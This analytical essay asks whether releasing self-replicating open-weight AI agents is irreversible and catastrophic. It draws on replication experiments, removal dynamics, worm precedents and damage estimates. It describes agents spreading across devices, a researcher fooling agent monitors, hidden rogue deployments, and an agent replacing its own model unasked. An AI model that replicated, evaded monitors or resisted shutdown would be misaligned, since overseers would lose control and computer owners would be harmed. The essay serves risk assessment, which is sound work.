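The results are good evidence that an open model can complete the whole sequence under favourable conditions. But they provide little evidence about whether an agent could survive for weeks, when it would encounter many kinds of machines and people trying to remove it.

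### Who supplied the skill

The person who launched the chain of three copies supplied rented machines and one prompt, which contained no attack code and nothing about the later targets. The agent found a different flaw at each stage and decided how to use it. Anyone with that prompt, the same software and equally weak targets could presumably have got a similar result without understanding what the agent was doing.

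Experts had already done a great deal of work. Alibaba trained the model, programmers built the harness, and Palisade's researchers tried 22 versions of the prompt and ran more than 1,000 experiments. The person who releases the agent needs little skill because they can copy what these people made.

Skill is harder to pass on in biology than in software. People can copy a written protocol but not tacit knowledge, whereas an agent's harness can include many of the adjustments its programmers learned to make, and every later user gets them with the download. Retrying is also much easier with an agent. A failed cell culture can waste days of work, while a failed agent run on an A100 costs about $2 and takes no human labour.

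But nobody in the Palisade experiment was a novice. A trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran for virus work would give beginners a computer and an open model, and count how many could start an agent that was still running on an isolated network a month later. Without such a trial, the claim that release takes little skill is an inference from what experts needed to do. Experts may not notice how much they know, such as how to choose a model that fits the hardware, recognise an error message or tell that an agent has stalled. A beginner might give up at any of these points.

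### How far behind open models are

The best models are closed, so the models that people can download are always somewhat behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind when their weights were released.

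The research group Epoch AI found a similar average of four months for the first part of 2026. Both measures count only released models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the delay behind the best existing models is probably longer.

Open models are further behind in hacking, which matters more for an agent that has to take over computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had the highest hacking score of any open-weight model. In mid-2026, the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought the earlier GLM-5.2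 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

AISI's tests give a rough idea of how GLM-5.2, a newer open model, might do in Palisade's experiment. AISI's short tasks range from ones that suit a technical person with little security knowledge to ones that normally take more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level, but on longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5. In Palisade's experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of runs and Opus 4.5 in 16 percent. GLM-5.2 might fall anywhere between them, or below both if it had to copy its own much larger set of weights.

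Running such a model at home will take longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one top gaming GPU, costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the delay in practical use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Better software has continued to make local models more capable. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the top score on a general index among open models that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 two years later, with no increase in memory.

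In a talk summarized by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. This would have to be a new, more efficient model, since GLM-5.2 doesn't fit on the card. If Osman is right, hacking skills that closed models had in February 2026 could reach gaming computers after about 22 months. That is slower than Epoch AI's range suggests, although Osman called his forecast conservative.

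### What the delay does to the premise

When a new ability first appears in a closed model, not just anyone can release an agent that has it. People who can rent several powerful GPUs can do so after perhaps half a year, and people with a good gaming computer can a year or more after that. N, the number of people able to make an attempt, therefore rises in stages.

The first stage gives defenders some time. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave only selected defenders access, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. In their tests, simple techniques overcame its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers work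 for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's ranking also supports their view that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable.

How much the delay helps depends on the kind of harm. Last year's hacking skills may be of little use against software that developers have since patched. But if a model can give useful advice on making a pathogen, that advice does not become harmless when better models appear. A six-month head start would have done little for the people in Bostrom's story, because they could not have made their cities able to withstand the bomb.

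### Would real defences bring the need for skill back?

O'Reilly criticized Palisade's test environments as too soft, which suggests that agents would find real networks harder to break into. On a monitored network, an intruder has to avoid detection, move between machines with different protections and change plans when defenders respond. METR found that agents in mid-2026 were still significantly worse at challenges of this kind.

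AISI's results support this. One of its tests is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no active defenders. A novice who released GLM-5.2 against a well-run company would probably fail. An expert might get the agent past the step where it stalled, but only by staying involved or by preparing it for that step beforehand.

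Later evidence shows that AI can build working attacks on real software as well as test software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build them for six recent releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 of compute each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. This is much harder than breaking in through a planted flaw. It is still only one part of an attack, because the researchers chose the target and the model did not have to avoid detection on anyone's network.

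An agent whose only goal is to survive can also avoid well-defended companies and look for neglected machines. It then needs enough skill to break into the least secure computers that can run its model, which may be scarce.

Even against good defences, not everyone who launches an agent would need to be an expert. One expert could build a harness that handles the difficult steps and give it to everyone else. Air and colleagues cite work in which the security company AISLE found that small open models with well-designed harnesses can match the best models on some hacking tasks. This would resemble Szilard's problem with the physicists, whose secret was safe only as long as none of them talked.

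But publishing such a harness would also give it to defenders, who could run it against their own systems, repair the flaws it found and learn to recognise its behaviour. A private harness would stay effective for longer, but few people could use it. N could become very large only after a harness was public, and by then its chance of success, s, might already be falling. But s would fall more slowly where owners delayed repairs, and the model inside the harness might find new flaws as owners fixed the old ones.

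## Can a released population be removed?

An agent that reaches a neglected machine can stay there until somebody removes it. The easy-nukes argument requires a release to be irreversible. Whether it is depends on whether people are trying to remove published weights or running copies, which behave very differently.

### Published weights and running copies

Nobody can recall published weights, and they can sit on any number of private disks without any activity that would reveal them. But a running population of agents needs processors, electricity and network connections. Each copy stops when its machine does, and the population can shrink to nothing if enough copies stop.

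The best evidence for the Type-1 view concerns weights. The *International AI Safety Report* and *The Closing Window* are both about models people have already downloaded. But some supporters of the view also claim that running agents can't be removed. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, who told The Guardian that a rogue AI would soon be impossible to shut down, since it could spread copies of itself across thousands of machines in many countries. People who hold the malware view, such as O'Reilly, are also talking about running copies, which they expect defenders to find. Both sides could agree that weights are impossible to recall and still disagree about whether running agents can be removed.

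Vaccination had eliminated smallpox from the human population by 1980, but laboratories kept samples of the virus. Similarly, defenders could remove every running copy of an agent while its weights stayed on thousands of disks.

Because the weights are permanent, someone could launch the agent again after each removal, and defenders would have to keep clearing new populations even if they succeeded every time. If clearing each population took three months and someone launched a new one every month, about three would be running at any time.

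### When a population shrinks

A population grows only if its members make copies faster than people remove them. R is the average number of new copies each copy makes. It equals a copy's average survival time divided by the average time it takes to make another.

Suppose a population would double every three days if nobody removed anything. Each copy doesn't have to make a new one every three days to achieve this, because the new copies soon start copying too. One every 4.3 days is enough. In general, the population shrinks if

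L < D ÷ 0.693

where L is the average time a copy survives, D is the doubling time without removals, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a doubling time of three days, copies must therefore survive for less than about 4.3 days on average.

The table varies both numbers.

| Doubling time without removals | Longest average survival at which the population does not grow | Copies survive 2 days | Copies survive 5 days | Copies survive 14 days |
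|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 days | Doubles every 3.6 days | Doubles every 1.4 days | Doubles every 1.1 days |
| 3 days | 4.3 days | Halves every 2.6 days | Doubles every 22 days | Doubles every 4.3 days |
| 7 days | 10.1 days | Halves every 1.7 days | Halves every 6.9 days | Doubles every 25 days |
| 14 days | 20.2 days | Halves every 1.5 days | Halves every 4.6 days | Halves every 32 days |

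Defenders have much more time when agents copy themselves slowly. If a population doubles every two weeks, defenders can shrink it even if they take an average of almost three weeks to remove each copy. If it doubles every day, that average must be under about a day and a half.

Even when defenders remove copies faster than new ones are made, removing the whole population takes time. A population of 10,000 copies with a three-day doubling time and a three-day average survival would halve about once a week and take roughly 90 days to fall to a single copy. Reducing average survival to two days would shorten this to 34 days.

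A population can also grow even when defenders remove most copies quickly. Suppose they remove 90 percent of copies after one day, but the other 10 percent are on neglected machines and last for 60 days. The average survival time is then 6.9 days, well above the 4.3-day limit, so the population grows. Improving the response at well-run companies would barely change this result, so defenders would have to reach the neglected machines.

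Growth slows as suitable machines run out. In the simplest model, where a cleaned machine can catch the agent again, the population settles at a fraction 1 − 1/R of the suitable machines, with R measured at the start of the outbreak. If R is 2, the population settles at half of them. Defenders would have to make at least half of the suitable machines immune to end such an outbreak without removing copies any faster.

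### Why one release could be enough

An agent population with R above one keeps growing after launch without further human help, because the agents copy themselves. In this respect, agent release is closer to "moderately easy bio-doom", where one success among many attempts is enough, than to easy nukes, where each destroyed city requires another bomber.

Even if R were above one, not every launch would succeed, because the first copy or its first few descendants might disappear before copying themselves. In the simplest version of the model, a population that starts with one copy dies out by chance with probability 1/R. If the doubling time is three days and copies survive for six days on average, R is about 1.4, and 72 percent of single-copy launches fail. But if ten people each launched one copy independently, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one population took hold.

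One person could improve the odds by starting with more copies. Ten copies would give that person the same 96 percent chance as ten separate launches. The number of willing people could therefore matter less than it does with bombs, even if each attempt were not very reliable.

Agents resemble a pathogen less closely once their population is established. Defenders can lower R during the outbreak, perhaps within days, by fixing a software flaw or blocking a type of network traffic, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Agents also spread by occupying computers rather than by making people ill, so their population could become very large without doing much harm.

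### Anthropic's study of cheap devices

Most discussion of self-replicating agents concerns powerful GPUs, which are scarce and usually have attentive owners. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) considers household devices instead. Zhou and Freeman work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

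One experiment tested whether such hardware could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total. They used a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each ran a piece of it (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens, or short pieces of text, a second (Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes.

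The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment showed only that the model could run on them, not that it could get onto them. In another test, a small model with nine billion parameters did the set-up and got a model working on eight of nine types of hardware. This ability is an advantage over ordinary malware, which usually fails on devices its author didn't plan for.

The third experiment came closest to full self-replication. The researchers started a worm on a simulated network of eight Android devices to find the other machines and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. In the remaining trial it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Zhou and Freeman say stronger models can also do it. Models with 30 billion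 parameters or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a TV box. According to 华尔街见闻, it installed a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, on each device. The study therefore found one model that could manage the spreading and others that could run on cheap hardware, but none that could do both.

Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, pointed out that the simulated devices also required no password, that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, and that the agents' instructions told them to spread. Nolan quotes him calling the experiment "engineered to succeed". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the study found a working worm, but Zhou and Freeman described the results as an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as Saxton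 reports. An explicit instruction to spread is also realistic for a deliberate release, because the person who launches an agent can give it one.

### How hard would such a population be to remove?

Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days for a replicator on cheap devices. They say the replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would probably take a day or more to make.

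If no devices were removed, one infected device would grow to two million in about 63 days if the number doubled every three days, or in about five months if it doubled every week. Two million is roughly the size of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of infected devices that criminals control remotely) made up mostly of off-brand TV boxes. Kimwolf did not use an AI model to spread, but it shows that criminals can find this many poorly secured devices.

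Household devices suit a slow population because their owners rarely inspect them. Someone may notice a film stuttering but is unlikely to check which programs the TV box is running. If copies survived for three months on average and the population doubled every three days without removals, R would be about 21. Defenders would then have to protect about 95 percent of suitable devices to stop the outbreak by protection alone.

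Internet providers could change this calculation by detecting the transfers and quarantining the affected customers. Even a compressed model takes up several gigabytes, and Stanciuc notes that the transfers would pass between devices that don't normally communicate. If providers quarantined these customers within four days on average, R would fall below one even if no owner noticed anything.

This would require broad cooperation. As in the example with neglected machines, a minority of providers that did nothing could keep the average survival time above the limit. Quarantined customers would also lose their internet connection over a device they thought was working normally. 华尔街见闻 mentions a slower remedy, which is to make devices harder to break into. Britain, for example, has banned the sale of smart devices with weak default passwords, but such a law does little for devices people already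 own.

A large population on these devices would be hard to remove but not very powerful. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. Renting that many chips at the November 2026 price would cost about $1.4 million a year. Two million devices, split into groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but each copy would take minutes to write a few sentences.

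ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder for such replicators to spread through, but also to prepare for a world in which they are "here to stay". That would be a reasonable precaution when the danger is this uncertain, but it isn't evidence that removal will fail. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge the risks of downloadable weights.

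### Has the forecast come true?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified test by the end of 2026. Replicators that carry their own weights might become possible soon afterwards.

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly reported a small model doing this. The forecast still had a few weeks left, and laboratories don't test every new model for self-replication or publish every result, so it was too early to call the forecast wrong. Even if a small model passes the test, it will have done so on unlocked devices with no defenders.

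Very small models can be unreliable. Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, the same amount as in one of Anthropic's TV boxes, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It correctly interpreted "about a third" as 33, but it also tried to control a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One informal trial is little evidence about models 26 times as large. But a model that has to fit on a single cheap device will be much closer to Saxton's than to GLM-5.2, and it will have many chances to make such a mistake in a copying process with many steps.

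### Hidden clusters and determined searches

Agents with more money or skill might rent or steal better hardware and hide it. In its 2024 threat model, METR found no decisive barrier to large populations of agents. Its analysis depends partly on whether the authorities could find these hidden clusters of computers.

One argument that a released population could not be removed is that it might divide into separate cells, each with its own accounts, machines and ways of avoiding attention. If there are 100 cells and investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, five survive on average. If the search then stops and the survivors double every three days, there are 100 again within two weeks. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived in a similar way, despite large efforts to eliminate them.

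This works only if the cells fail independently. Cells that run the same model in the same harness will tend to make the same mistakes, so investigators who learn how to find one may be able to find most of the others. Human insurgents naturally differ from one another, but copies of a program would have to make themselves different, which takes planning and an understanding of what investigators look for.

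In 2025, agents had trouble even with simpler forms of persistence. UK AISI reported that the best models it tested on RepliBench did well at obtaining compute but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep access. The institute treats failure on these tasks as evidence that a model probably can't replicate on its own.

METR examined much stronger models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR found it plausible that agents at these companies had a motive to start a small "rogue deployment" and could do so, meaning a group of agents that no person knew about or had approved. But the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut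 it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A company investigating its own agents controls the computers they run on, can read their reasoning and can stop them all at once. Someone searching for a population in the outside world has none of these powers and may need help from thousands of computer owners in many countries. The finding therefore doesn't show that the authorities could remove agents that had already spread elsewhere. It does suggest the best agents of early 2026 were not very good at surviving against people seriously trying to stop them. The agents that people could download then were weaker.

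Companies may also be slow to notice that they need to investigate. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing the role of an AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. A population running open weights outside these companies would have no such monitor, because nobody would be collecting its reasoning.

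Even if hidden agents would survive a police search, they may be a lower priority than other AI risks. An agent that can avoid shutdown may still lack the skill or resources to cause a disaster. Criminals who run the same downloadable models and keep helping them may also be more dangerous than agents that have to spend much of their effort avoiding shutdown.

### Conficker and Mirai

Nobody has yet had to remove a large population of AI agents, so the closest precedents are ordinary computer worms. Two of them show different ways a population can persist.

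Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it first used. It reached several million machines. Security researchers then took over the internet addresses it contacted for instructions, and its makers abandoned it. About a million machines were still infected six years later, and about half a million in 2019. These counts are approximate because they are based on IP addresses, which can change over time or be shared by several machines.

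If the peak was six million, the population halved about every two years and four months over the first six years. That is very slow, given that the worm had no owner, anyone could install the repair, and its opponents were unusually well organized. The machines still infected belonged mostly to people who didn't know about the infection or had no reason to care.

The Mirai malware spread in 2016 through cameras, routers and other devices with default passwords. It reached about 600,000 devices that November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of the following February. Restarting a device removed it, but a device that still had the same password could be reinfected within minutes, so removing single copies did little to reduce the population. Mirai's creators had also published its code, and other people made new versions that continued to spread after the police caught the creators in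 2017.

Mirai therefore combined the two kinds of irreversibility. The original population shrank by more than 80 percent in three months, but the code remained available and produced new populations for years. Published weights could likewise produce new populations of agents after the first had shrunk.

Society contained both worms well enough to keep the internet working, but it did not remove them. This weakens the reassurance that society can contain a released agent "like other malware". The cases also weaken the idea that a population nobody can fully remove must be catastrophic, because most of the surviving Conficker infections did almost nothing after the researchers cut off their instructions.

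AI agents would be easier to remove than these worms in some ways and harder in others. Conficker was a small file that could run unnoticed on almost any Windows computer for years. A model needs gigabytes of memory and a lot of processing time, which limits where it can run and makes it easier for owners to notice. But an agent would need no outside instructions and might find another way to spread if it were blocked, whereas Conficker could not come up with a new plan when researchers took over its addresses.

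### Would released agents become obsolete?

Defenders' models keep improving, while a released agent starts with the model it had at launch. People who hold the malware view can therefore argue that removal gets easier over time. Suppose R is 1.5 at launch and better defences reduce it by 10 percent a month. It falls below one after about four months, and the population then starts to shrink without any single decisive action against it.

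If owners guard new GPUs more closely as rental prices rise, an uncontrolled population of agents might also have to run on ageing chips that make up a shrinking share of the world's supply.

Agents might avoid this by changing models. New open weights appear every few months, and an agent that can install a model on an unfamiliar machine may also be able to install a better one on its own. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance replaced the model that powered its future instances, although nobody had told it to.

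An agent that upgraded whenever it could would stay behind by about the delay between closed and open models, which AISI put at four to seven months for hacking in mid-2026. The delay would be longer for an agent confined to small models. If these delays held steady, R would fall only if defenders gained more from each advance than the agents did.

Agents may also be able to improve without a new release. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that edited its own weights and raised its score by 6.6 points. In Anthropic's study, a small model that left notes for later copies improved without any change to its weights. Nolan reports that its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

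These are laboratory results, and upgrading would be riskier for an agent on its own. A new model may not fit on its hardware. Downloading one creates another large transfer that a provider could notice, and a failed installation could leave the agent unable to run or repair itself. The new model might also refuse to continue the task. Each of these failures would remove a copy, but in a large population, the copies that upgraded successfully could replace those that failed.

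Developers could slow this process by not publishing their most capable models. Agents already running would then have to rely on the best weights available and on whatever improvements they could make themselves.

Obsolescence also helps defenders only where they use their better tools. Conficker was obsolete within months because Microsoft's patch blocked its original route of infection, but it lasted for more than a decade on machines that nobody updated. Similarly, an old agent might have no chance against a company with the latest defensive model but still survive on a forgotten server or TV box that its owner may never check.

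## How much harm could one release do?

In the easy-nukes story, Bostrom stipulates the harm. Physics fixes the energy of a nuclear explosion within fairly narrow limits, and nobody can reduce it once the bomb has gone off. The harm from an AI agent depends on its goal, its ability, how long it runs and how hard people work to stop it. An agent on a forgotten server may only waste electricity, so anyone who applies the argument to agents has to show that a release would be destructive.

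Bostrom's estimates start from a technology that lets an average person easily kill at least a million people. Given that, he thinks the technology may be roughly as likely to let the same person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. People disagree about whether releasing an autonomous AI agent would kill even a million.

### The worms of 2017

The best evidence of how much harm self-spreading software can do comes from WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that struck within seven weeks of each other in 2017. Neither used AI, and both broke into Windows computers using a tool that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published.

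WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and a security researcher activated a kill switch on the first evening. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reported a security company's estimate that losses exceeded $1 billion in the first four days, mostly because large organizations could not work. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* took its headline figure from the risk-modelling firm Cyence, while other groups expected hundreds of millions. These loss figures were quick forecasts, not counts of actual losses.

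*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared English hospitals that the worm had infected with those it had not. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. At standard rates, the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, although Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm. Across the health service, at least 139 of the cancelled appointments were for patients with possible cancer.

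The British government estimated WannaCry's cost at about £92 million, assuming that it had disrupted 1 percent of all health services, including family doctors. That figure includes £73 million for restoring data and computers afterwards, which Ghafur and colleagues left out.

NotPetya did more damage. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to tax software that about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread abroad through the Ukrainian offices of international companies. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their data. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that the worm paralysed 17 of the shipping company Maersk's 76 ports, and that Maersk took ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers and almost two months to recover fully.

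A White House assessment put the total damage at $10 billion. For *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles, and identified eight listed companies with combined direct losses of about $1.8 billion. They estimated a further $7.3 billion in losses from the fall in profits among those companies' customers. Their total of $9.1 billion is close to the White House figure, but it leaves out firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and hospitals.

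Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If that meant 80 percent of the money lost, and $9.1 billion were the other 20 percent, the total would be about $45 billion. Ukraine alone would have lost roughly a third of a year's output, which is hard to believe. The 80 percent may instead be a share of infected computers. The $10 billion figure is best treated as a rough guide to the scale.

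Crosignani and colleagues called NotPetya the most damaging cyberattack up to that time. Poor records make later attacks hard to rank. After a breach at the education platform Canvas, for example, the attackers claimed 275 million records, but public filings confirmed only about 18,400 affected people (Stevenson 2026, *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*). One of the clearer cases is an October 2026 attack on the grocery company Ahold Delhaize, which will reportedly reduce the company's sales by €200 million to €250 million (Kovacs 2026, *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack*). That is similar in scale to Maersk's loss of $250 million to $300 million from NotPetya, but a small fraction of the total losses from that attack.

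### 8,200 NotPetyas

These figures allow a rough estimate of N × f × s × h, with harm measured in dollars instead of deaths. If everyone were able to release a destructive agent, and one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people were willing to, there would be 8,200 releases. If every release succeeded and caused $10 billion of damage, the total damage would be $82 trillion.

Bostrom's economic threshold is a loss of half of world output for ten years. If output is $100 trillion a year, the threshold is $500 trillion, which is six times the combined harm from the 8,200 releases. Recent estimates of output are closer to $120 trillion, which would raise the threshold to more than seven times that harm.

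The assumptions are also very generous, because each release would have to do as much harm as an operation that a military intelligence agency carried out with a stolen American tool. If only one in a hundred did, and the others did negligible harm, the total would be $820 billion, or less than 1 percent of one year's output. Damage also differs from lost output, since the money a company spends rebuilding its computers counts as somebody else's production.

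A worse attack would change the result. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Held to ransom* (2019) describes a modelled ransomware attack that spreads by email, affects more than 600,000 businesses and costs $193 billion. These figures come from the most severe version of the scenario, according to Lloyd's *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*.

| Average damage per release | Total for 8,200 releases | Share of the $500 trillion threshold |
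|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.8 trillion | 0.2% |
| $10 billion, as with NotPetya | $82 trillion | 16% |
| $61 billion | $500 trillion | 100% |
| $193 billion, as in the modelled attack | $1,580 trillion | 320% |

The outcome in the last row is impossible, since it would mean losing more than 15 years of world output and affecting 4.9 billion businesses, many times the number that exist. Simple multiplication fails at this scale because the attacks would overlap.

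### Overlapping and spreading damage

Different releases would attack some of the same machines, and a worm can't shut down a factory that another worm has already shut down. If each release hit a random 1 percent of the world's vulnerable computers, a hundred releases would disable about 63 percent of them, and the hundredth would add less than 0.4 percentage points.

Each attack also gives the remaining targets a warning, though many ignore it. After WannaCry, millions of computers still lacked the available patches, and NotPetya did more damage seven weeks later. Maersk's managers had not carried out a planned security redesign before NotPetya hit the company, but afterwards they approved almost every security feature the technical staff requested.

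Damage can also compound. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers says this happens because losses spill over to economically linked firms, and because many firms share the same weaknesses and so can fail together. Servers inside Maersk failed together in a similar way. About 150 of them controlled access to the company's network, and each was meant to restore the others, but NotPetya knocked out every one that was online. The recovery team found an intact copy only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana.

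Crosignani and colleagues give the best measurement of the spillover. Customers of the eight companies lost four times as much as the companies did, and those with few alternative suppliers suffered most. But the researchers found no significant losses among the companies' own suppliers or among their customers' customers, so the damage spread only one step down the supply chain. Affected customers drew on cash reserves and bank credit, and maintained investment and employment.

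These cushions worked because most suppliers and banks were operating normally. If thousands of releases happened at once, the alternative suppliers and the banks would be in trouble too, and losses might spread much further. To reach $61 billion per release from direct losses like those in 2017, the total would have to be more than 30 times the direct loss, compared with about five times for NotPetya. An attack on one part of the economy can't show whether so large a multiple is possible, which is the main reason to treat the sixfold shortfall as an estimate, not a safety margin.

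### Attacks on infrastructure

The harm from an agent could extend far beyond the computers it affected if people depended on them for food, power, medical care or money. Cyberattacks already have physical effects. AFP's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026) describes an October attack on between 150 and 200 Intermarché shops and almost 100 belonging to Coopérative U. Paris prosecutors said it had also caused fires. Stevenson reports that a serious cyber incident in late November made Britain's welfare department shut down its online benefits and pensions services, which disrupted access for millions. Investigators were still looking for the cause.

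These events are good evidence that important systems are exposed, but they don't show what an agent could do alone. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* also reports a former White House cyber chief's warning that autonomous attacks are already here. The 84 percent figure is a poor measure of the damage agents cause, because a link to AI could mean anything from help with an email to control of the whole attack.

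The worm that Guan and colleagues built is more direct evidence. WannaCry and NotPetya each carried a fixed set of methods, so a fixed set of repairs could stop them. The AI worm devised its attacks as it went. It read public warnings about three flaws that researchers had disclosed after its model's training ended, and exploited them. Guan and colleagues expect this flexibility to lead to more damaging criminal campaigns. Their worm ran only on an isolated network, so the size of the increase in damage is unknown.

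How much harm an agent can do depends on its access as well as its skill. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), whose *Playbook* introduced the idea of a lasting "state of vulnerability", recommend limiting what an AI system can reach and what it has permission to do. A released agent starts with no authorized access to a power station or a bank, and has to steal access or trick somebody into granting it. A company's own agent may have such access from its first day. A fairly weak agent that an organization trusts could therefore do more damage than a stronger one with no owner, which supports the ordinary-release view more than the comparison with bombs.

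### Help with other weapons

An agent that helped somebody make a contagious pathogen could cause harm without the limits that apply to software, because the pathogen would spread without computers and disconnecting a network wouldn't stop it. This is the most plausible way for a single release to kill millions. Even so, reaching Bostrom's threshold would take almost 500 epidemics of the size Righetti estimates.

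In experiments from 2026, AI made little measurable difference to novices' work in a laboratory but a large difference to their work on a computer. None of those experiments tested an agent acting without its user.

It's also unclear how much harm releasing an agent would add. Someone who wants help with a weapon can download a model, remove its safeguards and ask it questions at home. That person doesn't need to release an agent, and would probably find it more useful to keep control of it. In that case, the danger comes from publishing the weights. Release would matter more if an agent could pursue the project alone, by finding willing collaborators or running an automated laboratory, but the evidence so far concerns laboratories that people built, stocked and repaired.

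### Money and influence

Agents could also do harm more slowly, by gathering money and influence until people can no longer easily oppose them. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, describe how an AI might gain influence by winning people's trust. They expect some users to become attached to AI companions and demand rights or autonomy for them. A released agent with human supporters would be harder to remove and could ask them to do things it couldn't do itself.

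Most of the evidence for this route comes from scenarios and small cases. METR's estimate of income from fraud comes from a model, and the claim that Automaton's agent supports itself comes from an advertisement. MJ Rathbun's article about Shambaugh did not get the agent's code accepted.

Suppose a population of agents earned $145 million a year, the 5 percent share of email fraud in METR's example. Even if it doubled its income every year, it would need almost 13 years to reach $1 trillion a year, or about 1 percent of world output. It would outgrow the email fraud market long before that and have to move into much larger businesses, where more people would notice it.

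Wealth is also not harmful in itself. An agent might spend its money on compute and do little else, or it might buy the access and physical help that released agents lack. Defenders would have years to respond to agents accumulating wealth, compared with hours for WannaCry. But for much of that time the agents could look like ordinary businesses, and people might see no reason to intervene until the agents had become hard to challenge.

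### An actor instead of a weapon

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish tools, which people use to pursue their goals, from agents, which pursue open-ended goals themselves. Unlike a bomb, which doesn't choose a new target after someone arms it, an agent makes many decisions after its release, and the person who releases it can't be sure what they will be.

One release may do less harm than the releaser wants. ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it couldn't form long-term plans, hack computers or spread. More capable models may refuse, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals.

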